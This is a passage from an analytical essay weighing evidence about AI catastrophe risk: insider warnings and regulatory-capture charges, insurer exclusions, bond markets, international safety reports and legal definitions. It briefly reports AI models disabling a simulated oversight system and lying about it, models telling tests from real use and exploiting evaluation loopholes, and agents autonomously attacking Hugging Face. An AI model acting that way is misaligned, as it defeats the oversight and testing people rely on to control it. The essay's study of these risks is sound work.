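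Forecasters of slow harm also have to predict how institutions will respond, and the response can change the outcome more than the technology does. After the flash crash, US regulators limited how far a share's price can move within a few minutes. Governments could also soften job losses, but people disagree about how. Karger and colleagues found that 72% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public was keener than economists on the last two. Forecasts that ignore such policies will probably be too gloomy, though assuming the policies will arrive in time may make a forecast too optimistic.

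Slow harm involves no single event, like the flash crash, that prompts regulators to act, and by the time a trend is beyond dispute it may be hard to reverse. This problem is worst when power becomes concentrated, because the parliaments, courts and newspapers that would have to respond are losing their influence.

Researchers can make slow harm easier to detect by choosing a measure and a comparison group in advance. For jobs, they can compare firms that adopt AI early with similar firms that adopt it late, as the Danish study did in a simpler form. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are trying something similar for finance with Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into a simulated market. Researchers can't do the same for democracy, because the forecast covers only eight countries and all of them are adopting AI at once.

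## What insiders, insurers and investors say and do

Staff at AI companies work with unreleased models that outsiders cannot study, so their testimony could fill some of the gaps that experiments and statistics leave. Many of them also own shares in their employers. Insurers and investors know less about the models, but they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

How much weight testimony deserves depends on what the speaker can know and what they gain from being believed. An engineer can reliably report what a model did last week, but has no special knowledge of epidemics or of how governments behave in a crisis. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction depends on many things he can't observe. According to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which is hostile to the warnings, he also conceded that Anthropic lacks a plan for aligning superintelligent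 AI and may not be on course to produce one. That admission deserves more weight than his percentage, because he leads that research and the admission embarrasses his employer.

### The statements of 2026

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn of a "real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow such research. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they give no probability of catastrophe.

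The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, don't all agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he would prefer a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders take loss of control seriously, but not that 1,100 of them expect it.

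Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, though Musk's three-word reply committed him to very little.

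Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a law that Amodei outlined on 30 November. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block models that failed safety tests. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before making its models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

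David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't.

### Are the warnings marketing?

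If company leaders did not believe their own warnings, we would expect them to speak up when it benefits them, propose rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and give up little of value.

The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown is consistent with a commercial motive. He made it in the run-up to a share sale that, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Investors could take a warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to seize the internet as evidence that the product works. But warnings can also feed a backlash against AI, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which supports Sacks, mentions a report that Anthropic would list such a backlash as a risk to its business.

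Racing to build AI while warning about its dangers looks hypocritical, but it also fits Amodei's stated view that others would build AI anyway and that a careful company at the front can improve the rest. Because both explanations predict this conduct, it is weak evidence for either. Suppose a company that privately dismissed the danger had a 60% chance of warning about it, and one that believed in the danger had an 80% chance. If you were initially 50% confident that a company was sincere, hearing its warning should raise your confidence to only 57%.

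The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that an earlier proposal published by Anthropic would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most startups would be exempt. The burden would fall hardest on companies just above the thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. Anthropic wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do, which could bring in smaller developers. Sacks's charge therefore overstates what the earlier proposal would do, but it could prove true of later versions.

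In September, Townhall pointed out that Amodei had not mentioned product liability and argued that liability would cost Anthropic more than audits would. A company seeking protection might offer to accept audits in return for immunity from lawsuits. But in November, thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that complying with the new rules should not shield companies from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. This counts against the charge of regulatory capture, though the proposal costs Anthropic nothing unless Congress acts on it.

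Critics have a stronger argument when they ask who would do the checking. Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator, and Sacks says METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A government could address this by choosing the evaluators itself. The blogger thezvi, who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, adds that companies have so far given evaluators less than the "employee-like" access they promised.

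Regulatory capture can happen even when the danger is real. Malone News compares AI companies to the large Chicago meatpackers, which had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them export. Some meat really was unsafe when Congress expanded inspection in 1906, but the large packers also benefited. They got the Treasury to keep paying for inspection, while smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements.

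### Conduct that marketing does not explain

Many of the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A share sale in 2026 can't have caused either belief, though it may affect how forcefully each man repeats it.

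Some insiders have risked money or left their jobs so that they could speak openly. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is weaker evidence. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested it was "orchestrated". Townhall notes that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and that the first accounts to spread the post belonged to heads of groups with funding linked to an Anthropic investor. This shows that Coxon planned the publicity, as people who take a story to a newspaper usually do,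 but not that he was lying. His short time at Anthropic is a better reason to discount his testimony. He had worked there for four months at most, so he had seen less than a long-serving colleague.

Companies have also delayed some of their own work. Altman said OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks fairly points out that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). But a company that believes its own warnings might still slow down only briefly by itself, perhaps for six weeks, if it feared losing its lead to a less careful one. Outsiders can't easily tell when training would otherwise have started, so the delay is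 weaker evidence than a resignation that anyone can confirm.

All this makes it unlikely that the warnings are only marketing, but the people giving them can be sincere and still be wrong. They also influence one another. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, so the company has gathered people who were already worried. If 500 of them agree that AI is dangerous, that is much weaker evidence than if 500 people who had joined for other reasons agreed.

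### Reassurances from people who profit from speed

Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, the kind of company he says the rules would hurt. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and a slowdown could reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Both men's reassurances deserve the same skepticism as warnings from a company about to sell shares, though their interests don't make them wrong.

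People who offer reassurances can also take on financial risk to back them. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely should expect unlimited liability for one to cost little, and should be willing to accept it. An investor who calls the danger hype but wants protection from lawsuits over it is less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor are more credible sceptics because they don't sell AI models.

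Sacks's position is also milder than his slogans. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in May 2025 as calling loss of control a legitimate worry, but one that people had exaggerated far beyond the evidence. President Trump went further and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The two men reject the warnings for opposite reasons. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, while Sacks thinks the regulation would make those leaders richer.

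### A warning without its evidence

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement does not name the algorithms or explain the methods. Publishing these details could help attackers, but without them, outsiders have to take the central claim on trust.

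Anthropic had published two other cryptographic attacks in July, so the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green could discuss them in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). Nobody can discuss the December findings in the same way, but other things can be checked.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the agency heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. The British and American statements may therefore rest on the same evidence. Still, the agency employs people who can judge such a claim, and endorsing a false one would damage its reputation.

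The companies are also acting on their warning. They had planned to move their systems to newer "post-quantum" encryption over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to check part of this by July, because they can test which encryption a public website offers. The work is expensive, but the companies would have had to do it eventually, so the only extra cost is that of hurrying.

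People who knew the secret evidently didn't think a collapse of internet security was imminent. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in the statement that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. These two claims make the announcement less dramatic and easier to prove wrong. The British agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

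Cryptography has precedents for both trusting and distrusting secret evidence. In the 1970s, America's National Security Agency (NSA) influenced the design of a widely used cipher without explaining why, and many people suspected a back door. Academics discovered a new kind of attack around 1990, and it turned out that the designers had already known about it and strengthened the cipher against it. But documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had promoted a random-number generator with a back door.

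Companies could make secret warnings easier to check later by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long report, but if the company releases the report years later, anyone can confirm that it hasn't been changed. This would prove what the company knew and when, though not that it was right to keep the report secret.

Even a complete proof would show only that AI can help to find serious flaws in cryptography, which makes large cyberattacks more plausible. It would not be evidence about whether AI systems will try to take power.

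### What insurers refuse to cover

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

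Insurers can refuse to cover AI errors without thinking they are likely. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs roughly 77 times as much money in reserve.

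An executive at the insurance broker Aon described the same worry when the exclusions became public. The executive said insurers could survive a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Insurers reacted similarly to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the cost of future attacks so that insurers would cover terrorism again. No terrorist attack on that scale has hit the United States since. The exclusions showed that insurers could not price the risk, but would have been a poor forecast of how often such attacks would happen.

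Some insurers sell cover for AI failures they can define. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from chatbot errors. Insurers seem comfortable with ordinary AI mistakes unless many happen at once.

Insurers' catastrophe scenarios show how large such an event might be. In 2023 Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined a cyberattack on a major payments system. They estimated it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the worst. Even the mildest is 22 times the $100 billion threshold for a major harm event. But this was a stress test of what would follow if the attack happened. The imagined attack did not depend on AI, so the test doesn't measure how much AI adds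 to the risk.

Insurers also have little reason to study the very worst cases. Policies have upper limits, and an insurer can't lose more than it owns. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a $3.5 trillion disaster gains nothing commercially from knowing whether a $16 trillion disaster is possible.

### Interest rates as a forecast

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for a forecast in the bond market. They argued that people who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save, and that people who expect it to make them very rich have little reason to, since an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. Both groups should spend and borrow more now, which pushes up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

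A standard formula gives the real interest rate as roughly *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*. Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is growth in consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money comes to matter less to people as they get richer. With 1% impatience, no extinction risk, 2% growth and a *γ* of 1, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

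Most people are unsure whether anything so extreme will happen. Someone who sees a 10% chance that money will be useless to them in ten years, through death or extraordinary wealth, should pay about 10% less for a bond that matures then. Spread over ten years, this raises the interest rate by about one percentage point:

| Chance that money is useless in ten years | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
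|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 23 |

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% when Chow and his colleagues published their argument to about 1.9% at the end of 2025. If AI had caused the whole increase, it would correspond to roughly a 4% chance of either extreme. But other causes, such as heavy government borrowing, could easily explain it. AI companies' borrowing for data centres also raises rates, whatever lenders believe about extinction.

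Bond prices at the end of 2025 were therefore strong evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth or extinction within ten years. They can't rule out that investors shared Hubinger's estimate. A 10% risk of extinction would add a percentage point to interest rates, which could be hard to distinguish from the effects of other factors, and the effect of a 1% risk would be too small to detect.

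The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Under the same theory, this would mean that investors had become less confident of rapid growth or less worried about extinction. But there were few releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks.

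The theory may also be wrong about how people behave. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI might save more, which would push interest rates down and hide the effect of other people's fear of extinction. Investors may also not have thought about the risk of extinction. Chow and his colleagues reply that anyone who spots such a mistake can profit by betting that rates will rise. But they benefit only if other investors change their minds early enough for them to spend the money.

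### Nobody collects on extinction

A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless, because nobody would be alive to collect. The price of a contract that pays $100 if humanity survives is no more informative about the risk of extinction. That contract pays in every future where money is any use, so it should sell for the same price as an ordinary bond.

Share prices have the same defect. If investors believed there was a 10% chance of extinction, shares, bonds and cash would all become less useful to hold, but that belief would give investors no reason to prefer one over the others. Anthropic's high valuation shows that investors expect large profits if the economy survives, not that they consider the company's warnings false.

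A bet can get around part of the problem if the person who doubts the catastrophe pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. For Yudkowsky, this is a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who wanted cash might accept the same terms, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

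Market prices can be better evidence about disasters that leave survivors. In late 2023 the insurer Beazley sold $140 million of cyber catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but can lose their money if a major cyber event causes large enough claims. If investors thought a botnet like the one Amodei describes was likely, they should demand more interest on such bonds. But the interest would also reflect the risk of large cyberattacks that have nothing to do with AI.

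## How official assessments weigh the evidence

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even when nobody can say how likely a disaster is. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the governments that had attended set up a regular scientific review to help them. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published in February 2026 and assesses research published before December 2025.

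More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio led a writing team of over 30, which had full control of the content. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft. The British government commissioned the work and its AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, according to the report's Office of the Chair. The report makes no policy recommendations.

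Under the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government or any of the 100 experts who contributed, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks probabilities of extinction have no basis. Comments from both camps tend to make a text's wording more cautious, so its firm statements deserve more weight than the same claims from either man alone.

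The most visible dissent came from the United States government, which backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. Scientific disagreements appear in the text, usually as what "some experts" believe, with no count of the contributors on each side.

### From documented harm to contested projection

Bengio and colleagues group risks by cause, but acknowledge that the evidence for them is uneven. Some harms have already happened, while other risks rest on laboratory studies, modelling or theory. The wording varies accordingly:

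| Risk | Main evidence | Stated as fact | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content used for crime and abuse | Documented harm | Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual images | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Biological weapons | Tests of knowledge and laboratory skill | AI can give detailed, relevant help | How much this raises the risk of an attack |
| Loss of control | Experiments and disputed projections | AI shows early signs of the necessary abilities | Whether it will happen, how and when |

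The report describes harm from fake content as already happening. Executives have transferred millions to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate someone. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them. But victims are often too embarrassed to come forward, and Bengio and colleagues describe systematic data as limited. "Well-documented" here means that the harm certainly happens, even though its total is unknown.

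OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons. That possibility may justify caution, but it is not an estimate of the risk. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on whether models provide such help in practice mixed, since one recent study found substantial help and earlier ones found little or none. Active Site's laboratory trial, which was inconclusive, came too late for them to include.

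Loss of control is a "hypothesised" scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts find it plausible that this could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues gave no probability for loss of control, and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause it.

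Their "early signs" include an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements about it afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that models can do this, but weaker evidence that they would do it without that instruction.

Bengio was blunter in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, saying a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". That is his opinion as a researcher, not a finding of 100 experts.

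### What changed after February

Parts of the report went out of date within months. It stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world, and that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days with no human directing the steps. The report also stated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, but by May METR had measured 3.1 hours for one model.

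Two updates, including the *First key update* (2025), followed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, but none seems to have followed the second edition. A newer body, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, has partly filled the gap. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. The panel's 40 members broadly agreed on the text but did not have to endorse every point.

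In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, the panel's co-chair, listed three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The February report had used nearly the same list. Bengio said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

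The two documents define loss of control differently, so the brief does not necessarily reverse the February judgement. In the brief, it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The agents arguably met that definition for several days in July, but not the February one, because the companies regained control at modest cost.

According to its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, relies on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but the panel declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Bengio leads both bodies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

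### Legal definitions and risk registers

Scientists can leave a threshold vague, but a law has to specify whom it covers and when. Official texts do this in very different ways:

| Text | What counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
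| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society | No number |
| UK National Risk Register (2023), "catastrophic" impact | More than 1,000 deaths, among other measures | None for AI |

SB 53 also covers only incidents in which an AI gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The law's threshold for deaths is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's for a major harm event, but its financial threshold is 100 times lower. Thousands of separate AI frauds would not count, however large their combined losses, because the damage must come from one incident.

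The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is a rough measure of a model's capability, so it identifies a possible hazard rather than a level of harm. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently, to mean the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs. They class loss of control as a malfunction, while EU guidance treats it as a systemic risk.

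Britain's risk register scores sudden emergencies by likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact rating. It listed AI only among "chronic" risks, long-running problems that the register describes but does not score. Neither the lack of a score nor the words "catastrophic risk" in California's law shows how likely officials or legislators thought an AI catastrophe was.

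Governments also publicly disagree about how seriously to take the danger. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration in September that AI must remain under human control, and raised the idea of an international institution to set standards. At the same meeting, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. His government nevertheless agreed with China that month to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These positions don't show how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. A country could reject international control because it thinks the danger is small, or because it doesn't trust other countries.

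### How much proof to demand

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that those people could reasonably reject. By this standard, a government needs evidence that a sceptical developer would accept before it imposes a restrictive rule, such as a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download. They also argue that precautions can do harm. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find flaws.

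Precautions can cause harm. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that using less heating in cold weather killed more people than the accident itself.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell take the opposing view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy should rest on evidence, but argue that demanding a lot of it before acting favours inaction. Harms that have already happened and can be readily counted are the easiest to study. Evidence about other dangers often depends on what AI companies let outsiders see, and companies can gain from prolonging doubt. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." If the harm would be irreversible, conclusive proof may come too late to act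 on.

The tobacco comparison is only partly convincing. By 1969 there was already strong evidence that smoking kills, and the companies were trying to obscure it. There is little evidence for or against extinction by AI. Without some limit, the argument could also justify precautions against any disaster someone can describe.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is also incomplete. They want governments to justify a rule to the people it would burden. Having no rule burdens the people who would suffer in a catastrophe, and a government that waits has not justified that burden to them either.

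The two camps are closer than this suggests. Kapoor and Casper both helped write the international report, and both camps want governments to collect more evidence. The camps disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

### Producing the missing evidence

Casper and his co-authors propose more than a dozen measures that would help people study AI risks without limiting what companies can build. For example, developers would register their models, report incidents, document how they assessed the risks, and let outsiders test the models.

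SB 53 already requires some of this. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. However, three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most near misses would probably not qualify, including the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, in which nobody was hurt.

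Shared reporting would help because, as the UN panel notes, no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such reporting but did not recommend any one approach.

Better testing is harder to achieve. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes it harder to trust a test that finds no problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure testing facilities and methods for assessing loss of control among its priorities.

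### When a disagreement about probability matters

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a government is considering three measures for the next decade. All the figures here are invented. The expected saving is the probability of the catastrophe, times $1 trillion, times the share of the risk that the measure removes:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Saving if the risk is 1% | Saving if the risk is 0.01% | Break-even risk |
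|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $5 million | 10% | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.005% |
| Outside testing | $1 billion | 50% | $5 billion | $50 million | 0.2% |
| Long pause | $200 billion | 80% | $8 billion | $80 million | 25% |

Outside testing is worth its cost if the risk is 1% but not if it is 0.01%, so two officials with those estimates would have to settle their disagreement about the risk before they could agree on testing. Both should still support incident reporting and reject the pause.

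A disagreement about probability affects a decision only if the break-even point lies between the two estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should make the same decision about all three measures as someone who puts it at 1%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%, both above a break-even point of 0.2%.

The break-even point also depends on the other inputs. If testing removed 5% of the risk instead of 50%, it would be worthwhile only at risks above 2%. People who seem to disagree about the probability of catastrophe may instead disagree about whether the proposed rule would work.

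The same figures can illustrate when waiting for evidence is worthwhile, a choice that both official reports call the "evidence dilemma". Suppose an official thinks that 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right. The average is about 0.5%, which gives testing an expected net gain of about $1.5 billion. If a study could first show which figure is right, the official could skip testing in the low-risk case, and the expected gain would rise to $2 billion. The study would therefore be worth up to $475 million.

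But if the danger is spread evenly over the decade, each year of waiting gives up $250 million of expected protection, so waiting for a study that takes longer than about 1.9 years is worse than starting the tests immediately. If the government can pay for testing year by year and stop at any time, it can do better by starting the study and the tests together and cancelling the tests if the study is reassuring.

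### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

These calculations become unreliable when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If a government values each life at $10 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Any measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth $80 billion. If the calculation also includes trillions of people who might live in the future, almost any expense seems justified. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger with no weapon persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

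Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in a trillion by judgement alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey, changing the answer format lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction by a factor of 750,000. Correcting an error that large would reduce the $80 billion to about $107,000.

The sum can also leave out equally small chances that a rule does harm. For example, a rule might give the lead to a less careful developer. A one-in-a-million chance that the rule causes extinction would cancel the whole benefit.

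Very low estimates of risk are just as fragile. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the calculation behind such an estimate may be wrong. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations has a serious flaw, and the true risk in those cases averages 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated figure.

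Neither a 1% risk nor a 0.1% risk is tiny in this sense. Britain's register includes a band for emergencies with less than a 0.2% chance of happening, and governments prepare for some of them. When a measure seems worthwhile only because of a minute chance of extinction, officials can check whether preventing smaller disasters, such as ones just above California's threshold, would be enough to justify it.
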